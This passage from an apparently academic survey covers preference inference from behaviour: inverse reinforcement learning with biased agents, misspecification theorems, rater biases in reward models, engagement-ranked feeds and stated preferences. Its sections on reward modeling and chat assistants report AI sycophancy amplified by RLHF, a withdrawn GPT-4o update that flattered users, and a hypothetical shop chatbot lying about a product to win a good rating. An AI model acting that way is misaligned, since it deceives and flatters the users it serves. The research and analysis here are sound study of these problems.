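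The "people" in the tests were simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal and five had biases. Two of these were naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one wasn't confident enough. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score is the share of the maximum reward that someone would earn by acting optimally on the inferred rewards:

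| Method | Average over all 12 agents | Optimal agent only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network adjusted from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal agent | 71.9% | 98.1% |

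Learning the bias added 7 to 10 points to the score compared with assuming Boltzmann noise. With known rewards, the gain was largest for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive discounter, the score rose from 77% to 98.5%, although the network that started near optimal scored only 76%.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using a neural network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That conclusion is right for agents without noise. The exact planner wrongly assumed that the naive agent was optimal, yet it recovered 96% of the reward, while the learned networks recovered 91% and 87.5%. The wrong assumption did little harm because the score depends mostly on finding the best square, and an agent that eventually settles there shows where it is. The conclusion doesn't hold for most of the noisy agents, because the exact planner made no allowance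 for noise and recovered only 9% of the reward from the plain Boltzmann agent. Better engineering could also make the networks more accurate.

In the row with the random start, the network was given the same behavior as the one that started near optimal, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The useful inferences depended on either the normative assumption that the agent plans well or someone who already knew the rewards on most of the maps.

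Neither option seems likely to help with the smoker. If the network starts out rational and the reward for smoking can differ between occasions with and without a cue, the rewards of +1 and −1 fit her behavior perfectly, so training would give the network no bias. The experiment could reveal a consistent bias because thousands of maps with different rewards shared one planner. To use known rewards, the researcher could pay the smoker for simple tasks and learn how she plans in them. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so how someone puts off paperwork may not predict how she reacts to a lighter.

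### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when the researcher understands a bias perfectly, biased behavior is often better evidence of preferences than unbiased behavior.

In one of their examples, a person on a small grid can walk to a nearby reward worth either 0 or 1, or take a longer route around a hole to a reward worth 4. A rational person always heads for the 4, so a researcher learns nothing about the nearby reward from their route. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward if it is worth 1, so a researcher who knows about the short horizon can infer its value from the route. Beth's detour around the donut store was similarly informative because it made sense only for a narrow range of preferences.

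Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which gave different weights to speed and other things. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic similarly. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward function gave speed enough weight. The researchers measured accuracy by *log loss*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability inferred for the true reward function. Guessing equally among four gives $\ln 4\approx1.386$. Watching the seven-step drivers lowered this only to 1.383, but watching the three-step drivers lowered it to 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about 50% for the true reward function.

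In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested led to better inference at some strength than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. At other strengths, many of the biases made inference worse. Irrationality helps when it makes people with different preferences behave differently.

All of this requires the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the inference was sometimes worse than keeping the prior. This can happen because log loss is high for confident mistakes. With two equally likely reward functions, a researcher who learns nothing has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, but a researcher who becomes 99% sure of the wrong function has a loss of $\ln 100\approx4.6$. On the grid, someone who can look only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward without noticing a much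 larger one. Under the Boltzmann model, this is strong evidence that the larger reward isn't much better.

More encouragingly, the researcher often needed only the right type of bias, not its exact strength. Assuming a low discount factor for an agent that was short-sighted in a different way, with a short planning horizon, still gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann noise. This suggests that a researcher who suspects present bias should include some version of it, even if nobody knows the true discount function. But the tests were simulations in which the researchers knew what kinds of bias were possible, whereas the type of bias is in dispute for the smoker.

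### How wrong a behavior model can be

These experiments cover particular biases. A general theory should say which departures from the assumed model are harmless. Let $f$ be the behavior model that the researcher assumes and $g$ the one that the person follows. With unlimited data, the researcher finds a reward function $R_1$ for which $f(R_1)$ matches the observed policy $g(R_2)$, where $R_2$ is what the person really prefers. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if the two reward functions are then always equivalent:

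$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\implies R_1\equiv R_2$$

They also require that $f$ would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can. "Equivalent" can mean that both reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

Even by the weaker standard, a model that assumes optimal behavior is not robust to any departure from that assumption. The Boltzmann model, however, finds the right best policies as long as, in every state, the person takes the best action most often and has some chance of taking every other action. Suppose the smoker prefers abstaining by 1 unit, and a mild bias raises her smoking from 27% to 40% of occasions. The Boltzmann model then infers a preference of 0.4 units for abstaining, which is too weak but has the right sign. If the bias raises her smoking to 60%, the model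 infers that she prefers smoking. The impulses and habits that matter in practice often make the worse action more common, and no guarantee covers those cases.

By the stricter standard, the only error that the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of $\beta$, which just rescales the rewards.

A wrong discount factor is more troublesome. Take the smoker whose cigarette is worth 3.5 and whose morning cough is worth −5, and suppose that she discounts by 0.9 per step but the researcher assumes 0.8. The researcher then accepts any reward $a$ for smoking and $c$ for the cough that satisfy

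$$a+0.8c=-1$$

One solution, $a=-17$ and $c=20$, fits her behavior perfectly. But with her actual discount factor it gives smoking an advantage of $-17+0.9\times20=+1$, so an assistant that planned with it would encourage her to smoke. Even if the researcher makes a smaller error and assumes 0.89, $a=-179$ and $c=200$ lead to the same bad advice. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for every model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, the loan-like changes to rewards that cancel out over time, unless the person's actions don't affect what happens next.

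A mistake about how actions lead to outcomes has similar effects. For example, large rewards and penalties that cancel out if a cough is exactly 50% likely no longer cancel if the true chance is 51%. The researcher can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the smoker abstains because her pack is empty, the researcher might count that as a choice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong the inferred rewards can be, on a scale from 0, if two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as bad. A smoker who smokes on 50.1% of occasions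 and one who smokes on 49.9% behave almost identically, yet under the Boltzmann model they have opposite preferences. Ignoring tiny rewards would not solve this, because large rewards can cancel and leave only a tiny preference.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and some of the worst cases are implausible, since few people would value getting a cough at 17 units. If the researcher knows that the cough is worth between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the advantage of smoking by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can help, provided the true reward function isn't excluded. This is harder to ensure for "wanting" than for coughing, because it isn't obvious in advance how much people could value a cigarette.

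### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they also begin with a bad case. Suppose a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an unknown number $\theta$ determines whether they prefer low or high settings. Suppose also that this person prefers low settings but overvalues settings very close to 1. Because that range is so narrow, their behavior is almost the same as a Boltzmann model predicts. But a researcher who uses that model and observes only a setting of 1 will wrongly infer that the person prefers high settings. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a quirk for any data set of continuous actions.

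The quirk has to sit exactly where the researcher happened to look, which is unlikely. To exclude cases like this, Hong and colleagues assume *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

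Here $\theta^*$ are the true parameters, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's policy $\pi^*$ in a given state. A larger $c$ means the fit gets worse more quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. Halving the error of the behavior model halves the upper bound on the squared error of the rewards. The assumption can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

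They also tested the idea with ten people playing a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play toward the way these people played.

This is good evidence that better behavior models can help with real people, but the task was easy in that the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the researchers knew that position when they built the model of the players. Skalse and Abate add that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because two tiny reward functions can be close together and still reward opposite behavior. The limit also helps little in the smoker's case, because the behavior model's error is large to begin with. If she prefers abstaining by 1 unit, the Boltzmann model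 predicts that she will smoke on 27% of occasions around cues, but she smokes on 73%.

### What a reward model learns from its raters

The same problem arises in reward modeling when raters share a bias. Suppose a user says something false, and raters compare a reply that corrects the user with one that agrees. The correction is better by 1 unit, but the raters have an unconscious bias of 1.5 units toward agreement. They choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gives that reply a score 0.5 higher.

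Training a chat assistant on these scores can enlarge the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes training that raises the average score while keeping the assistant close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of one reply over another by the exponential of their score gap times the strength of the training. If the assistant initially agrees with the false claim 30% of the time and the strength is 4, a score gap of 0.5 in favor of agreeing multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^2\approx7.4$, which raises the rate to 76%. An assistant that almost never agreed with false claims before training would change little.

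Weak training increases agreement if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. With strong training, the few highest-scoring replies matter most, so agreement can increase even if corrections have the higher average. Shapira and colleagues found that such score gaps were common and changed the assistant's behavior in every setup they tested.

Current reward models still favor sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five models it tested, though the four newer ones did much better than the older one. Bias toward length is also well documented. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the replies raters choose are longer on average than the ones they reject, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The paper also lists biases toward overconfident replies, particular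 styles and redundant whitespace.

Correcting one of these biases may strengthen another. If engineers penalize length, training may increase other features that raise the score, such as a confident tone. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement, just large enough to stop training from increasing it. To apply the penalty, someone has to identify the replies that endorse a false belief. This is feasible for factual questions, using knowledge from outside the comparisons. It is less clear what to correct about length, because some longer replies are better and raters may prefer them for that reason.

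Companies often check the quality of comparisons by measuring how often raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check may miss biases from shared working conditions. If all the raters are tired at the end of a long shift and choose whichever reply is easier to read, they will agree with one another despite the bias.

### Checks an analyst can run

The most direct check is to simulate people with known preferences, run the inference on their behavior, and see whether it recovers those preferences. Chan and colleagues say they didn't use real people because an experimenter who asked people for their reward functions would have to assume which biases affect their answers.

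Simulation can reveal a problem with a method before anyone collects data. For example, a simulated smoker whose lighter triggers an impulse to smoke can behave exactly like one whose lighter makes smoking more worthwhile, so any method that uses only their choices will be wrong about at least one of them. Success in simulation is weaker evidence than failure, because the simulated people have only the biases that the researcher thought of.

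The researcher can also refit the same data under rival behavior models. This would have exposed the mistake about Alice, the procrastinator, because the model with hyperbolic discounting didn't imply that she was indifferent to her task. The findings of Chan and colleagues suggest that including different types of bias matters more than including many strengths of one type. If all the models lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is right, though they could still share a mistake. If they lead to different conclusions and fit equally well, the researcher should report the difference.

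*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to pay attention to it. In the model, the probability of a movement depends on each feature's importance multiplied by the person's attention to it, so the demonstrations can't separate the two. The method simulates demonstrators who do or don't attend to a feature, and compares how much the feature varies in those simulations and in the real demonstrations. The robot then says which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's preferences better than asking random questions did.

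A harder test is to predict what people will do after the environment changes. A researcher could fit a model to the smoker's behavior at today's prices and then see whether it predicts her response to a tax. If it doesn't, the model is wrong about her rewards or about how she acts on them.

Predicting an agent's moves well doesn't show that the inferred rewards are right. Shah and colleagues tested their methods on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. The randomly initialized network predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, more than any other method, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98%.

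The network predicted well because it had learned the planner and the rewards together, but nothing required it to give good squares high numbers. It could give them low numbers and learn to head for low numbers, and its predictions would be just as accurate, even when the walls move. The mistake shows up only when someone takes the numbers out of the network and gives them to a planner that seeks high rewards, as an assistant would. The researchers could measure the damage for simulated agents because they had chosen the true rewards themselves. Nobody knows the smoker's true rewards, and a correct prediction of her response to the tax would fit both a pull to smoke and a preference for smoking.

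## Inferring what users value from the logs of feeds and chat assistants

A company that runs a social media feed has far more data on its users than any researcher has on the smoker. Its logs record what millions of people click on, how long they watch and when they come back. Most feeds rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, likes and watch time. Ranking this way treats engagement as revealed preference, so someone who scrolls until two in the morning appears to want more of the posts that kept them up.

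### When longer visits are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even if the company only wants to make its users happy. Their model, like the economists' models of two selves, gives each user an impulsive system and a reflective one. The reflective system decides whether to open the app, and it correctly foresees how the visit is likely to go. After each post, the impulsive system moves on to the next one with probability $p$; otherwise, the reflective system can decide to leave.

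Suppose each post is worth $x$ to the user until they have had enough, and after each post there is a probability $q$ that they still want more. The time a post takes would be worth 1 if they spent it elsewhere. The part of the visit that the user wants then lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, with a net gain of $x-1$ from each. After that, the impulsive system keeps them scrolling for another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average. These are worth nothing to them and still take time, so each one costs them 1:

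$$\text{posts per visit}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{value per visit}=\frac{x-1}{1-q}-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content. With $q=0.9$ and $x=2$, raising it has these effects:

| Moreishness $p$ | Posts per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

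A company that watched only the middle column would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

Longer visits can also be good for the user. If the posts aren't moreish but stay interesting for longer, a visit of 14 posts is worth 14 to the user instead of 6. The company could try to separate these cases by looking at the length of every visit and not just the average, but it still couldn't tell $p$ from $q$, because swapping them changes neither the average nor the distribution of visit lengths. With $x=3$, a user with $q=0.9$ and $p=0.8$ gains 16 per visit, while one with $q=0.8$ and $p=0.9$ gains only 1, even though their visit lengths have the same distribution.

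Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even if nobody acts on impulse. If the time each video takes is worth 1 to the user, five excellent videos worth 4 each give a net value of 15, while twenty mediocre ones worth 1.5 each give 10 and take four times as long. Moreish content isn't always bad, because a funny post may be both more valuable and harder to stop at. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, but a platform can't tell from visit lengths whether these conditions hold.

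A few survey answers would help a lot. If users say they want to see ten posts per visit and actually see fourteen, the extra four imply $p=0.8$. The company could also ask users how satisfied they were after each visit. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer if $p$ is larger than $q$, and eventually rises if $q$ is larger, so the company could tell the two users above apart.

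The model treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption. It also assumes that users are unusually good at protecting themselves. Someone who doesn't foresee the extra scrolling might keep opening an app with $p=0.95$, see 29 posts per visit and lose 9 units each time (again with $q=0.9$ and $x=2$). That person's continued use is not evidence that the app benefits them.

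### Learning from when people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at return visits instead of what happens within a visit. They expect a useful visit to keep bringing people back for a long time, and an impulsive one to bring them back only briefly. In their model, the rate at which a person opens the app at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\Big[\alpha_I\,\nu_I\,e^{-\nu_I(t-t')}+\alpha_V\,\nu_V\,e^{-\nu_V(t-t')}\Big]$$

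Here $\mu$ is a base rate and the sum runs over earlier visits. On average, each visit leads directly to $\alpha_I$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha_V$ through value, and both numbers depend on what the person saw. The effects fade at rates $\nu_I$ and $\nu_V$. This is a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely.

Suppose we measure time in days, with $\nu_I=4$ and $\nu_V=1$. An evening of clickbait has $\alpha_I=0.4$ and $\alpha_V=0.1$, and an evening of good articles has $\alpha_I=0.1$ and $\alpha_V=0.4$. Each leads directly to half a visit on average, so counting return visits wouldn't distinguish them. But immediately afterwards, the clickbait raises the rate of return by 1.7 visits a day and the articles by only 0.8. A day later, the clickbait raises it by 0.07 and the articles by 0.15.

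Agarwal and colleagues prove that both effects can be identified from unlimited data of this kind if the two fading rates differ. They also assume that the company knows the relevant features of every post, that people see a sufficiently varied mix, and that what they see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds may well violate the last assumption, because they often adapt to a person's recent visits. If the two rates are equal, behavior depends only on the sum $\alpha_I+\alpha_V$, and in simulations of this case the estimates of what the person valued were very poor.

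The simulations also needed a great deal of data. The test of different fading rates used about a million visits by one simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave similarly, but this works only if those people also value similar things.

A more basic problem is that the theorem only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and treating the slow one as value is an assumption that doesn't come from the data. The assumption seems reasonable for news articles. It would be wrong for the smoker if her "wanting" had become sensitized, since sensitization can last for years, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. It can also miss real value, since someone who learns from one video how to fix a dripping tap has got a lot out of the visit but has no reason to come back.

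Companies have started to use later behavior in ranking, though not to separate impulses from value in this way. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, can approximate an item's long-term value from what people do soon after seeing it. The method rewards items that lead to more engagement later in the session and penalizes signs of a bad experience. For example, people who open an image for less than a second are much less likely to save something and more likely to leave immediately, which is good evidence that very short views are often mistakes or disappointments. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, moreish posts also lead to more engagement later in the session, so rewarding that engagement could favor them.

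### Choices and ratings as two mixtures

Anwar and colleagues, who give every item one value for enrichment and another for temptation, try to estimate both by combining two kinds of data. People choose what to watch according to one mixture of enrichment $u$ and temptation $v$, and rate it afterwards according to another:

$$\text{choice score}=w_C\,u+(1-w_C)\,v,\qquad \text{rating score}=w_R\,u+(1-w_R)\,v$$

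The crucial assumption is that $w_R$ is larger than $w_C$, because people usually think more carefully when they rate something than when they click on it. With known weights, these are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution for enrichment is

$$u=\frac{(1-w_C)\times\text{rating score}-(1-w_R)\times\text{choice score}}{w_R-w_C}$$

Suppose a video has a choice score of 4 and a rating score of 2. What this says about its enrichment depends on the weights:

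| Weight on $u$ in choices | Weight on $u$ in ratings | Enrichment $u$ | Temptation $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 4.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 | 1 |

If the user would otherwise do something worth 0, the first row implies that watching the video is good for them, and the second implies that it is bad. The closer the two weights are, the more a small error in either score changes the answer.

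Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with everything else from many users and items, assuming that enrichment and temptation each depend on a small number of features. This gives them much more information than two scores for one video. However, no amount of such data could rule out the last row of the table, which breaks the assumption that ratings weight enrichment more. That row is the first row with the names "enrichment" and "temptation" swapped. Swapping the names for every item, along with the weights, doesn't change any predicted choice or rating.

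Even a company that knew every $u$ and $v$ shouldn't always recommend the most enriching item, because the user may not watch it. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned the DVD unwatched four months later. Suppose a user would watch a serious documentary worth 8 only 10% of the time and a popular science show worth 4 70% of the time, and would otherwise do something worth 1. Recommending the documentary gives them 1.7 on average, and recommending the show gives them 3.1. Anwar and colleagues prove that if the company knows everything except which alternative the user will have that day, its best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest such average in each round.

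In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the values from data. But the simulated users followed the model that the method assumes, including its assumption that ratings weight enrichment more.

The test on real data is weaker than it sounds because much of the data was simulated. It used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million movie ratings that doesn't record what people were offered or what they clicked on. Anwar and colleagues used the dates of the ratings to simulate a plausible history of recommendations and choices. They also assumed that temptation has no effect on the ratings, as in the third row of the table. They fitted their model to this history, treated the fitted values as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of movie watching, in which their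 method again did better than the alternatives. The result suggests that the method works if ratings measure enrichment, but it can't show whether ratings measure enrichment.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used real Twitter feeds to compare what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

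Overall, users rated the tweets that the algorithm picked slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier, expressed more hostility toward the other political side, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed.

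These differences are fairly small, which suggests that engagement generally isn't a terrible guide to what people say they want. The two differ mainly on politics, where many people seem to engage with tweets they would prefer not to see. The participants' answers don't prove that the engagement is the mistake, since some people may feel they ought to dislike angry tweets. But the comparison is more informative than most, because both sets of tweets came largely from accounts the participants had chosen to follow or from an algorithm trained on their behavior.

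Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side hardly changed. A company that followed stated preferences might therefore show people fewer views they disagree with, but this is unclear because the pool of tweets was so small and the algorithm had selected half of it. A larger pool might contain polite tweets from the other side that people would be happy to read.

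The study also took only a snapshot, so it can't show how people's preferences or the available tweets would change under a different ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. And rating twenty tweets one by one is quite different from scrolling past them.

A newer, longer field experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that reduced the influence of very frequent posters, showed fewer toxic posts and favored constructive ones (Northwestern University, 2026). Researchers analyzed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that engagement with toxic posts overstates how much people enjoy seeing them. However, the researchers decided in advance which posts to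 show less often, so the experiment tested their judgment about what people would value rather than inferring those values from the logs.

### What it costs to steer an algorithm

People who know that a feed learns from their behavior may change it to influence what the feed learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort. In the paper's model, the user's reflective system decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive system decides for how long. The algorithm is optimized for long engagement and updates its model of the user after each item.

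Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to this person and the singer's songs are worth 8, but they listen to the singer for twice as long. If they always accept whatever comes on, the algorithm will keep playing the singer. To get calm music, they have to turn down songs they would have enjoyed. If enough other users want the singer, so that the algorithm plays the singer's songs by default, this pays off only if

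$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}}-r_{\text{singer}}}=\frac{10}{10-8}=5$$

The left side is roughly how many items ahead a person with discount factor $\gamma$ plans. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the person would have to plan ten items ahead to resist. Someone who plans less far ahead gives in, and the algorithm then learns to serve their impulses.

This is easier if people can signal disinterest with a small effort. With a button that takes 1 unit of effort to press, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 items to 3.5, because the person can show what they want without giving up as much music. The result is theoretical and assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how users of each type behave. It still suggests that a "not interested" button can be useful partly because pressing it takes effort.

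Such behavior makes it harder to infer preferences from the logs. A skip usually counts as evidence that the person doesn't like the song, but here the person likes it and skips it to change what comes next. Treating all users as strategic would also be wrong, since many people probably skip songs without thinking about the algorithm.

### Chat assistants and feedback in hindsight

Shirali applies the same model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that always validates people's feelings may keep them talking longer while delaying their progress, so a long conversation is as ambiguous as a long visit to a feed. Chat assistants also collect ratings, but these may not avoid the problem.

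In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. A small user trial had looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

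This case casts doubt on the assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices. A thumbs-up takes a second and comes right after the answer, when being agreed with still feels good. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, such ratings may put hardly more weight on enrichment than choices do, in which case comparing the two can't separate enrichment from temptation. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

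One response is to ask people later. Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates an answer immediately has to guess how things will turn out, so an assistant can earn a good rating by making the outcome look better than it will be. Suppose a television costs 5 and is worth 8 to a customer if it has a certain feature, but only 2 if it doesn't. The customer asks the shop's chatbot whether it has the feature, which it lacks. If the chatbot falsely says yes, the customer expects to gain 3 and rates the answer highly. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer doesn't buy the television, gains 0 and gives a lower rating. Once the television has arrived, the misled customer has lost 3 and would rate the false answer below the honest one.

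Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what would plausibly happen next and collect feedback after the simulation. In their experiments, including a study with human users, assistants trained this way helped people reach their goals more often and satisfied them more than assistants trained on immediate feedback.

Hindsight works well here because the customer is mistaken about a fact and learns the truth when the television arrives. It is harder to apply to an evening of scrolling or a cigarette. A smoker might be glad of the cigarette a minute later, regret it the next morning and no longer care a week after that, so the researcher would have to decide which of these moments counts as hindsight.

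## Using stated preferences, commitments and endorsement as evidence

If choices alone can't show whether the smoker prefers to quit, the researcher can ask her, see whether she pays for help in resisting cigarettes, and find out which of her own desires she approves of. Each method adds information that her smoking record doesn't contain, but each also has its own errors.

### What her survey answers add

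Nine of her ten survey answers favored quitting. To make them comparable with her choices, suppose the surveys ask about her next cigarette, with no cue around, and one answer in ten favors smoking it. The log-odds of saying that she wants to smoke are then $\ln(1/9)$, or about −2.2. In the same conditions, her log-odds of actually smoking are −1, which is the sum of her goal value $G$ and any standing pull $S$. Let $D$ be a distortion in what she says, such as a wish to please the interviewer, and let $m$ measure how consistent her answers are compared with her choices. Then

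$$G+S=-1,\qquad m\,(G+D)=-2.2$$

| Assumption about her answers | $D$ | $m$ | Goal value $G$ | Standing pull $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, and as noisy as her choices | 0 | 1 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Shifted by social pressure | −1.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unbiased, but more consistent than her choices | 0 | 2 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Shifted by strong social pressure | −3.2 | 1 | +1 | −2 |

In the first row, she wants to abstain much more than her behavior suggests, and a standing pull explains the difference. In the second, social pressure explains it and there is no pull. In the third, there is no social pressure and hardly any pull. In the last, she would like to smoke, but something puts her off. The surveys have taken the researcher from one equation with two unknowns to two equations with four unknowns.

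The researcher can measure part of the distortion by having her answer anonymously. If 20% of those answers favor smoking, their log-odds are about −1.4, so the interviewer's presence accounts for 0.8 log-odds units of the gap. But anonymity doesn't remove guilt, and she may also be telling herself what she would like to believe.

Her answers are more useful for measuring changes. Suppose the researcher asks the same question with a lighter on the table, and 10% of her answers still favor smoking although she now smokes 73% of the time. If $D$ and $m$ are the same as before, the lighter hasn't changed her goal value, and the whole increase of 2 in her log-odds of smoking comes from the pull. If instead 25% of her answers favor smoking, their log-odds have risen by 1.1. With $m=1$, the lighter has added 1.1 to her goal value and 0.9 to the pull. This works only if craving affects her smoking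 but not her answers, which is far from certain.

The way a question is asked can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If the smoker gives different answers to "Do you want to quit?" and "Do you want to give up smoking with your friends?", the smoker may not place a settled value on quitting that a survey could measure.

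### Limits people set for themselves

People can say in a survey that they want to cut down on a habit without changing what they do, so economists also look at whether people will restrict their own future choices. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

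The experiment had two treatments. One paid people \$2.50 for every hour they cut their use by during a three-week period, and was announced three weeks ahead. The other let people set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, although most people could get extra time, usually after a short wait.

The bonus cut app use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. People who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those who hadn't over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that, which suggests that app use is partly habit. The time limits cut use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, even though nobody was paid to set them. About 89% of the people who could set limits chose ones that would have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks.

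Allcott and colleagues model temptation as extra value that an hour on the apps seems to have at the moment of choice but not in advance. The bonus lets them express this in dollars. If \$2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes, and the response is proportional, then the limits' initial effect of 24.3 minutes a day corresponds to a temptation of

$$2.50\times\frac{24.3}{56}\approx1.09$$

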